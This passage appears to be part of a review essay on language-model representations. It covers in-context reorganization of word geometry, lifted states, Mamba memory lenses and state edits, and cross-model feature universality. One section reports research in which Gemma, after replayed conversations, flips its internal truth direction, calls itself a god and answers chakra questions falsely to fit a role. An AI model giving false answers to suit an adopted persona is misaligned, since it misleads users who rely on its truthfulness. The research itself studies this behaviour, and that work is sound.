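At each stage, Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over the last 50 tokens, then plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. The averages formed a slightly distorted version of the grid when the list was long, but no grid when it was short. In a similar test with a ring of words, "apple" and "orange" were near each other at layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides of the ring by layer 26.

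To measure the change without relying on a plot, they computed the Dirichlet energy:

energy = sum over all linked pairs of ‖average state of one word − average state of the other‖²

Suppose "apple" links to "car", "car" links to "bird", and each word's average is a single number. If the averages are 0, 5 and 1, the energy is 25 + 16 = 41. If they move to 0, 1 and 2, it falls to 1 + 1 = 2. In Llama-3.1-8B, the energy was lowest shortly before the model became much better at choosing valid next words. The energy would also be low if all the words had the same state, but the plots and the model's accuracy rule this out.

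A simple process could produce much of this geometry. In a random walk, the word just before "apple" is always one of its neighbors. If attention adds part of the previous word's state to the current one, the average state for "apple" will include a mixture of its neighbors' states, and the states of neighboring words will become more alike. The model could do this without treating "apple" as having a new meaning. However, in preliminary interventions, Park and colleagues found that changing the states along the main directions affected the model's ability to choose valid next words, so the arrangement seems to have some function.

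That function may be narrow. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often formed the right geometry in the same kind of task but couldn't use it flexibly. For some combinations of model and graph, the geometry appeared early and then deteriorated as the context grew.

The old relations can also survive alongside the new ones. Park and colleagues linked the days of the week in a shuffled order, which conflicts with the order learned in training. The two directions of greatest variation in the model's states still showed the usual ring from Monday to Sunday, and the next two showed the new ring. With enough context, the model followed the new links, even though the old relations accounted for more of the variation.

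### Answers that change sides in a conversation

Random walks are unusual text, but ordinary conversation can also change where a model places something. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied a direction that separates true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions together with both possible answers, and trained a classifier on the states at "Yes" and "No". For each question, they computed

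margin = classifier's score for the right answer − its score for the wrong answer

and added up the results. If the scores are 2 and −1, the margin is 3. If they later become −1 and 1.5, the margin is −2.5, and the wrong answer is now on the "true" side.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving it a few reversed answers turned the margin negative. The first classifier may therefore have tracked which answer the model was expected to give. To correct for this, Lampinen and colleagues also trained on opposite-day prompts, so the new direction had to separate true from false regardless of which answer the game required.

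They then replayed two written conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of each conversation. The model's answers changed similarly. After the chakras conversation, its accuracy on chakra questions fell from 78 percent to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99 to 95 percent.

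Lampinen and colleagues think the model's role explains these changes. In a replayed argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with each speaker. Science fiction stories moved it much less. When the model criticized its earlier claims about chakras, the margin partly recovered.

If this is right, the direction may always have tracked whether an answer suited the model's current role. A helpful assistant's role usually calls for true answers, and an opposite-day game needn't change which character the model is playing, so training on the game wouldn't separate truth from suitability to the role. The concept that moved would then be the one the researchers had in mind.

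The steering experiment is better evidence of a change in function. Pushing the state just before the answer along a second direction made "yes" more likely in an empty prompt, but "no" more likely after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, the push still made "yes" more likely, so a long context doesn't always reverse its effect.

### States that depend on the computation

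These results make it hard to say how many states a concept has without saying what the model is using the concept for. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, define types of input relative to a chosen computation. Two inputs belong to the same type if the model's relevant behavior is the same for both in every context under consideration. They hypothesize that models carry out some recurring computations through reusable components, which they call lifted states, and that inputs of the same type activate the same component.

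The definition is based on finite automata, abstract machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read symbols. In the smallest automaton for a task, two beginnings lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. In Wu and colleagues' sequences, EECD and EEECD would lead to the same state because both must continue with AB, while ABCD would lead to a different one.

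In a language model, Park and Choi write the hidden state as

h = a_1 φ_1 + a_2 φ_2 + … + r

Each φ is the fixed contribution of one lifted state, each a is the strength with which the current input activates it, and r contains everything else. So a lifted state is a component of the hidden state rather than a region of hidden-state space. Two inputs could share a lifted state and still have hidden states that are far apart because their values of r differ.

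The hypothesis predicts that the number of states for a concept depends on the computation. A network that names the current letter needs only one state for D, while a network that predicts the next letter in the CDAB sequences needs two. The hypothesis also predicts that changing a shared component should affect every input that relies on it, including inputs the change was not meant for.

Park and Choi tested the second prediction by teaching models arbitrary labels for numbers. They first labeled even numbers "positive", multiples of 3 "negative" and multiples of 5 "positive", leaving out multiples of 4 and any number that belonged to more than one group. The models generally extended "positive" to multiples of 4. Park and Choi then labeled multiples of 4 "negative" and repeated examples from the other groups with their original labels. Most models learned the exception but started to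 mislabel other even numbers. They made fewer new mistakes on multiples of 5, which were also labeled "positive". This happened both when Park and Choi retrained the models and when they only put examples in the prompt.

Park and Choi describe this as behavioral evidence. Similarity in how the numbers are written could also explain it. Because the groups don't overlap, every number in the multiples-of-5 group ends in 5. The other even numbers end in 2, 4, 6 or 8, like the multiples of 4 in the experiment. Any learner that treats similar-looking numbers alike would confuse the even numbers with one another more than with numbers ending in 5.

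A ring of four words, such as "apple", "car", "bird" and "sand", would make a cleaner test. A random walk goes from either "apple" or "bird" to "car" or "sand", so both words have the same distribution of continuations. The hypothesis predicts that their states share a component, even though the words are never next to each other. Minimizing the Dirichlet energy would instead place "apple" closer to "car" and "sand" than to "bird". Finding a shared component wouldn't be enough, because attention to the previous word could also produce one. Park and Choi require researchers to specify the type in advance and to show that changing the component alters the computation for all the type's members.

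Without the first requirement, the hypothesis could fit almost any result, because whenever two inputs had different states, one could say that they belonged to different computations.

### Which results conflict

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different properties of a state. Hu and colleagues found that context changes a word's position, while Xu and colleagues found that relations between concepts remained similar across sets of examples. Both findings can be true, especially if contexts move many words together. Population averaging depends on position, so stable relations don't guarantee that a region fitted in one context will work in another. The region can still work if the coordinates it selects move little.

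The results of Xu and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Park and colleagues, because both concern relations between concepts. The grid experiment contradicts the claim that these relations are "context-independent" if that means no prompt can rearrange the concepts. The results are compatible if it means only that the usual relations return whenever the examples support the usual meanings. The weekday experiment favors this weaker claim, since the usual order of the days remained visible even while the prompt imposed a different one.

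A state's function can vary independently of its position and relations. In Huber and colleagues' repeated blocks of text, the states drifted while the most likely next tokens stayed largely the same, so states can function similarly without being in similar positions. In Lampinen and colleagues' steering experiment, the same change to a state had opposite effects in different contexts, so a similar position does not guarantee a similar function.

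One experiment could measure all three properties on the same words. A researcher would fit a region for "apple" in ordinary text, give the model a long walk on a grid of words that includes "apple", and then return to ordinary tasks in the same prompt. Comparing the word's position with the fitted region would show whether it had moved, and measuring its similarity to other fruit words would show whether those relations had changed. Inserting the stored "apple" pattern before and after the walk would show whether it still made the model write about apples.

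## Whether different architectures and sizes share these states

Most experiments so far have used transformers, and many have used a version of Llama-3. Researchers have also looked for recurring states in other kinds of network, first by studying each network separately and then by comparing networks directly.

### Testing one model at a time

Wu and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks with 12, 24 and 48 hidden units on letter sequences and plotted five units from each. In all three, the activity followed the regularities of the sequence. Their unsupervised method also found similar numbers of chunks in the different networks. They call this consistency across architectures, but they describe the networks as differing in number of units. Similar counts don't mean the states are similar, because any network that predicts these sequences well has to distinguish the same situations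 and so needs about the same number of states, however it arranges them.

The language models in the word test were the encoder of T5-small, a 169-million-parameter RWKV model, a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, and Llama-3-8B. Population averaging reportedly gave consistent results across these architectures. The comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, because size and training data vary too. Llama-3-8B is about 60 times as large as the Mamba model, so if it produced fewer false alarms, the cause could be its attention, its size or its training text. The RWKV and Mamba models give the fairest comparison because they are similar in size and were both trained on the Pile, a public collection of text.

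Success in all four models tells us more than any difference between them, because it shows that a region can detect a word even in a network without attention. But a fading record of the token could also explain this success. That objection applies less to the tests one or two tokens away from the word. However, T5's encoder attends in both directions, so if it receives the whole passage, detecting "cheese" from the state before that word would not be prediction.

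In Mamba, Wu and colleagues tested the hidden states but not the memory that each layer carries from token to token.

### What Mamba keeps in its memory

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, examined both places with the J-lens, which links a state to the words it makes more likely. They studied three generations of Mamba, with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, and compared them with Pythia-2.8B, a transformer, and Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA model that combines Mamba-2 layers with attention.

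Wang and Reid built a lens for the memory by measuring how a small change in each of its numbers affects the final hidden states, including effects that pass through the memory at later tokens. Both lenses convert their inputs into the coordinates of the final layer, so they could scale the two readouts to the same length and add them.

They tested the lenses on prompts with a known intermediate concept that the model needs but doesn't have to say. For each concept, they recorded its best rank in the vocabulary at any layer. They then combined the shares of concepts that ranked in the top 1, the top 2 and so on up to the top 100, giving the higher ranks more weight. A score of 1 means that every concept ranked first at some layer. These are five of the six kinds of task for Mamba-2:

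| Task | Residual stream | Memory | Both | Residual stream and scrambled memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

The last column is a control in which the researchers shuffled the memory's coordinates before reading it. For arithmetic and typos, the real memory did far better than the shuffled one. For poetry, the two did almost equally well, so the improvement over the residual stream is weak evidence that the memory contained the right word. In all four Mamba models, adding the memory to the residual stream improved the score on at least five of the six kinds of task.

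The memory can also keep a concept readable while it disappears from the residual stream. For the prompt "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border ...", the memory lens in one of Mamba-2's middle layers ranked "Seattle" first from "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" fell out of the top 100 at every layer during "its northern border" and returned at the last token. Other concepts behaved differently. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" became readable late in the residual stream and never entered the top 100 in the memory, but Mamba-2 still answered correctly.

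Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words the lens ranked in its top five at any layer. Near the end of the list, the average was 7.5 words for the memory of Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2 and 5.9 for Mamba-3, compared with 2.1 for Pythia's residual stream. The lens didn't read the information about earlier tokens that a transformer retrieves through attention, so the lower count doesn't mean that Pythia retains less. The count also depends on how many layers are read. For Mamba-1 it had been only 0.3 when the researchers used a few layers instead of all 63 that the lens covers.

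### Changing Mamba's states

Wang and Reid first changed the states with the exchange from the original J-lens study, which swaps the amounts of two concepts. This can backfire. Suppose that a state contains −0.5 of "Canada" and 0.1 of "Brazil". After the swap it contains −0.5 of "Brazil", so the model becomes less likely to say it. They therefore devised an edit that always pushes toward the new concept:

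new state = h + |h·a| (b − a)

Here a and b are the directions of the old and new concepts, each of length 1. If they are at right angles, the edit in this example adds 0.5 of "Brazil" and removes 0.5 of "Canada", leaving 0.6 and −1.0. The table shows how often each method put the new concept among the five most likely next tokens. The researchers edited only the residual stream in Pythia, and both the residual stream and the memory in the other models.

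| Model | Exchange | New edit |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 61% | 75% |
| Mamba-1 | 19% | 96% |
| Mamba-2 | 34% | 99% |
| Mamba-3 | 28% | 93% |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 21% | 100% |

The table shows that a low success rate can reflect the choice of edit rather than the absence of a usable state. Someone who tried only the exchange might have concluded that Mamba's states are harder to change than a transformer's. The table doesn't show that the new edit is more efficient, because the two edits can differ in size.

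Getting a model to name a concept is easier than getting it to reason with the concept. If a researcher replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name, the answer should become "Isaac", but the new edit often made the models output the inserted concept itself ("Newton" in this example). The exchange usually left the original output unchanged, and it produced the intended answer on only 6 or 7 of 90 two-step questions in the Mamba models. However, it produced only 5 in Pythia, and none of these models could answer more than 27 of the 90 questions before the edit, so their limited ability is at least as likely as their architecture to explain the low scores.

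Differences within the Mamba family can be as large as differences between families. When Wang and Reid inserted a concept into a model's memory and asked the model to name it, Mamba-3 did so in 49 of 101 trials, Mamba-2 in 4 of 99 and Mamba-1 in none. They supplied the start of an answer that already acknowledged an inserted thought, so the models only had to identify it. Wang and Reid warn that their comparisons don't isolate the effect of architecture, because the models also differ in training, size and ability.

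### Comparing states when the coordinates differ

Even perfect results in every model would leave open whether the models arrange their concepts alike. To find out, a researcher can correlate single coordinates, fit a map from one model's states to another's, or compare the distances between states. These methods can disagree, as three invented models with two coordinates each show:

| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C |
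|---|---|---|---|
| cheese | (3, 1) | (2, 4) | (0.3, 1) |
| cake | (3, −1) | (4, 2) | (0.3, −1) |
| tax | (−3, 1) | (−4, −2) | (−0.3, 1) |
| law | (−3, −1) | (−2, −4) | (−0.3, −1) |

Model B has the same arrangement of the four words as model A, but rotated by 45 degrees and enlarged. Correlating single coordinates across the words detects only part of this similarity. The first coordinate of A has a correlation of 0.95 with one coordinate of B, but the second has no correlation above 0.32 with any coordinate of B.

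A linear map converts all of model A's states into model B's. B's first coordinate is A's first minus A's second, and B's second is the sum of the two. A researcher could work out this rule from "cheese" and "cake" alone, then use it to predict the correct states for "tax" and "law". The held-out words are needed to test the rule, because a linear map between two-coordinate models can fit almost any states for two words. With 4,096 coordinates, a map could fit about 4,096 words perfectly even if the models had nothing in common.

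Comparing the distances between concepts requires no fitting. In model A, "cheese" is 2 away from "cake" and 6 away from "tax". In model B these distances are 2.8 and 8.5, which are in nearly the same proportion. Model C is model A with its first coordinate shrunk to a tenth. Each of its coordinates correlates perfectly with the same coordinate in A, and a linear map converts A to C exactly. But in C, "cheese" is 0.6 away from "tax" and still 2 away from "cake", so its nearest neighbor has changed. An exact linear map can therefore exist between two models even when different concepts are similar in each.

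Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023), in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, compared about 20 language models with Wikidata, a database of facts such as which city belongs to which country. They took vectors that other software had already computed for Wikidata's entries and fitted maps between these and each model's vectors, using 16,000 common words to fit each map and 4,000 others to test it. With the best combination of model and Wikidata vectors, the correct entry was among the 50 nearest for more than 60 percent of the test words, compared with 1.25 percent by guessing. Larger models within a family usually did better. Their wider vectors can't easily explain this trend, because for one kind of map the researchers first reduced every model's vectors to the same number of coordinates. The maps did worse on words with four or more meanings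 than on words with one.

These results show that language models organize words somewhat like the database does. But the results are only indirect evidence that the models agree with each other, since two models could match different parts of the database.

### Neurons that separate copies of GPT-2 share

Two models are most likely to share the same units when they have the same design and training data. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their random seed. For each feed-forward neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated most highly with its own over 100 million tokens.

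"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compares each neuron in GPT-2 medium with every neuron in copies of the model trained from different random seeds. With so many candidates, some will correlate well by chance, so the paper repeats the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other copies. A neuron's excess correlation is the average correlation of its best matches among the real neurons minus the same average among the mixed ones. If those averages are 0.8 and 0.2, the excess is 0.6. The paper calls a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3 percent. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4.2 percent in GPT-2 small.

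The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter, one to a comma in the previous token, and another to medical text. Universal neurons tended to occur at similar depths across copies.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary. Models can also divide the same information differently. If one model has a neuron for cheese and another has four neurons for four equally common kinds of cheese, each of the four has a correlation of only about 0.5 with the single neuron. Subtracting the baseline puts all four below the cutoff, so none would count as universal. A neuron can have a clear meaning without an exact counterpart in another model, which is why the small share of universal neurons doesn't conflict with the later finding that most neurons have one main function.

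### Matched features in a transformer and a Mamba model

Mamba has no close equivalent of a transformer's feed-forward neurons, so Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared SAE features in Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Both models were trained on the Pile, use the same tokenizer and have 768-dimensional hidden states, although Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12. These similarities make the comparison much better controlled than the one between Llama-3 and the small Mamba model.

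The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer of each model and ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's features for the one with the highest correlation. They then repeated the search with other sets of features:

| Features compared with Pythia's | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random features, equally sparse | Almost always below 0.2 |
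| Mamba's features | 0.681 |
| Features of a second Pythia model with a different random seed | 0.725 |
| Features of a second set of SAEs, trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |

The bottom row shows how much of the mismatch comes from the SAEs themselves, since two SAEs trained on the same model's hidden states don't find exactly the same features. The average of 0.681 between architectures is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it looks, and it is only 0.044 lower than the average between two Pythia models. For more than 60 percent of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the second Pythia. Single neurons matched much less well across the two architectures, averaging 0.291.

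The gap of 0.044 may be slightly too small. Mamba has twice as many layers as the second Pythia, so the search covered twice as many candidates and was more likely to find a good match by chance. Wang and colleagues also searched from Mamba to Pythia to check that the direction of the search didn't affect their conclusions.

A more serious concern is that features may match only because both models read the same tokens. Features with a correlation close to 1 were mostly simple, and many responded to a single token. Two features that respond to "cheese" will match perfectly whether or not either model has learned anything about cheese. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on randomized transformers produce many features of this kind. The random baseline in the table replaces the features but not the models, so it doesn't rule out this explanation. Training SAEs on randomized versions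 of Pythia and Mamba would show how many matches come from the shared tokens alone.

More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. In many of these pairs, both features responded to the same theme but were most active on different examples. A low correlation can therefore mean either that two models represent a theme with different emphasis or that one of them doesn't represent it, so Wang and colleagues couldn't identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture.

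Matching features also tended to appear at similar relative depths. A feature in Pythia's sixth layer, for example, was most likely to have its match around Mamba's twelfth, which is halfway through each model. The two architectures therefore seem to develop similar features in a similar order.

### The same computation, one token later

Two models could have matching features but use them in different computations. Wang and colleagues checked one computation, called induction, in which a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a text contains "Ada Brown" and later "Ada", the model predicts "Brown".

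In a transformer, an attention head adds information about the previous token to each hidden state, so the state at "Brown" includes that "Ada" came before it. When "Ada" occurs again, another head attends to "Brown", the token that followed it earlier, and raises the probability that "Brown" comes next.

To find the equivalent in Mamba, the researchers replaced selected parts of its activity with activity from a text containing a different pair of words, and measured how far the score for the right continuation fell. Replacing the memory in layer 17 lowered the score by far the most. Before information enters that memory, a small operation called a convolution blends each token's input with the inputs just before it. This joins "Ada" to "Brown", so the model can retrieve the pair when "Ada" appears again.

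However, Mamba stores this information at the token after "Brown". Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in another task and don't know why it happens. A researcher who examined only the states at "Brown" could wrongly conclude that Mamba lacks a state that it forms one token later. Wang and colleagues compared the two circuits by inspection and did not measure their similarity numerically.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

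These pairs of models learned from the same text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that even networks with different designs, goals and kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, text and images are both shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either will learn the same representation of that world.

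Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different models to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations are suitable for a model that has to perform many tasks. Larger models are more likely to find the best one. Deep networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

They derive one possible endpoint mathematically. Consider a model that learns to tell which things occur near each other. Under their assumptions, the dot product of its representations of a and b will approach, up to a constant,

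log [ P(a and b together) / ( P(a) × P(b) ) ]

For example, suppose that "cheese" occurs in 1 percent of passages, "wine" in 2 percent and both in 0.1 percent. If the words were independent, both would occur in only 0.02 percent. They occur together five times as often, so the value is log 5, or about 1.6. A model trained on photographs would arrive at the same value if cheese and wine appeared together equally often in pictures.

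The derivation assumes that every event corresponds to exactly one description and one image, with nothing lost in either. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data don't meet this assumption. No obvious image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example. The derivation also concerns models that learn to recognize pairs, whereas most language models learn to predict the next token.

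"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested whether language and vision models converge, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each captioned picture, it measured the overlap between the nearest other captions according to a language model and the nearest other pictures according to a vision model. Better language models agreed more with vision models. More detailed captions also improved the agreement, as one would expect if some of the mismatch comes from information that the captions leave out.

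The highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong or weak agreement. The test used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbors for each, so random overlap would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The agreement is well above chance, but on average fewer than two of the ten neighbors match. The test also compared whole captions, averaging the hidden states over all tokens, so it doesn't show that two models share a state for any particular word.

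### Scores that rise with width and depth

Huh and colleagues also cited evidence from measures that compare all the similarities between items at once. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that these measures can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common.

One cause is width. Random states with thousands of coordinates are nearly at right angles, so each is similar to itself and about equally dissimilar to all the others. Since this is true in both models, their tables of similarities look alike. The effect can be large for linear CKA, a common measure that scores agreement between two such tables from 0 to 1. If both models' states consist of independent random numbers, with n inputs and d coordinates, the expected score is roughly

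d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models would have a similarity score of about 0.33 if their hidden states had 512 coordinates and 0.80 if they had 4,096. Real hidden states are less evenly spread than random numbers, so the exact values would differ, but greater width alone can make models seem more alike.

Greater depth can also inflate similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 32 layers give 1,024. The best of 1,024 random scores will usually be higher than the best of 144.

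To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing between the two models' inputs, so that the states for one caption line up with the picture for another. They repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers, and take a threshold that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

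or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, an observed score of 0.85 becomes 0.25.

They then repeated the test on 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the researchers found no systematic increase in corrected CKA with model size. Nearest-neighbor overlap hardly changed, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. This measure needs much less correction because chance overlap depends on the number of neighbors and inputs, not on the number of coordinates.

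Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations are becoming more similar in which items are neighbors, but not in how far apart items are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because models that matched on all distances would also match on neighbors. Their tests compared language models with image or video models, so two language models could still match on more than neighbors.

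Even close agreement between models wouldn't settle what their states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures aren't enough to establish a shared representation of reality, and that one also needs a criterion for what each structure represents. Suppose two models both have a state that recurs at "cheese" and sometimes at "tofu". The state could stand for cheese, with occasional errors, or for soft white food. Agreement between the models doesn't show which, because both could have the same ambiguous state. The paper suggests studying how systems use their representations in tasks, which is close to Williams's requirement that a correspondence explain success.

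### Whether agreement grows with size or ability

If convergence comes from learning the same world, a model's ability should matter more than its size. Hu and colleagues' results on how context moves words support this. They compared the pattern of movements in Qwen2.5-32B with those in other language models, using a version of CKA that corrects for small samples and Gröger and colleagues' shuffling method. Agreement correlated at 0.78 with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but at only 0.31 with its number of parameters, which was not statistically significant. A second measure gave a smaller difference, with correlations of 0.81 for MMLU and 0.67 for size.

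This comparison included only 16 models, and five came from the same Qwen2.5 family as the reference model. Models from one family probably share much of their training data, which could increase both their agreement and their scores on the same test. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate ability from training data quality. Repeating the analysis with a reference model from another family would show whether the pattern depends on Qwen.

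Results for other properties don't follow a single trend with model size. GPT-2 small had a larger share of universal neurons than GPT-2 medium. Boguraev and colleagues found that size had no significant effect on how well grammatical directions transferred between languages. These studies measure different things, so larger models could be more alike in which concepts they represent as similar without having individual neurons that play the same roles.

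How closely models agree also depends on the inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that every representation depends on both the model and the data it is processing, so the model's capacity alone is unlikely to explain agreement. For example, two models might have similar representations of captions of everyday scenes but much less similar representations of legal contracts. The paper adds that researchers do not agree on what models are converging toward.

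### Using one model's states in another

Researchers use model stitching to test whether one model can use another's states, which a good match between the states doesn't guarantee. They run an input through the early layers of one model, convert the resulting state with a learned map, and pass it to the later layers of the other. If the combined model still performs well, the later layers can use the converted state.

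Huh and colleagues review several successful attempts to join different models. Researchers have joined image networks trained on different datasets. They have also connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, well enough to caption pictures and answer questions about them. Another group combined an encoder for one language with a decoder for another without training a connecting layer. They described each text by its similarities to a set of reference texts, so the encoder's and decoder's coordinates did not have to match.

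Stitching shows that a simple map from one network's states to another's preserves enough information for a task. The two networks may still have different states, because the map can rearrange concepts, as the one from model A to model C did. A map trained on the task itself can also learn part of the solution.

A researcher can't copy a steering vector, such as Llama-3's "cheese" pattern, straight into Mamba, but a map fitted on other words could convert it. Hu and colleagues did something close to this when they predicted how context moves a word in a second model, but they predicted where the state would be, not what the model would write if someone put it there. With Mamba, a researcher would also have to choose whether to insert the converted pattern into the residual stream, the memory or both. On two-step questions, Wang and Reid's new edit gave the intended answer in 16 of 90 trials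 when they changed only Mamba-3's memory, and in none when they also changed the residual stream.
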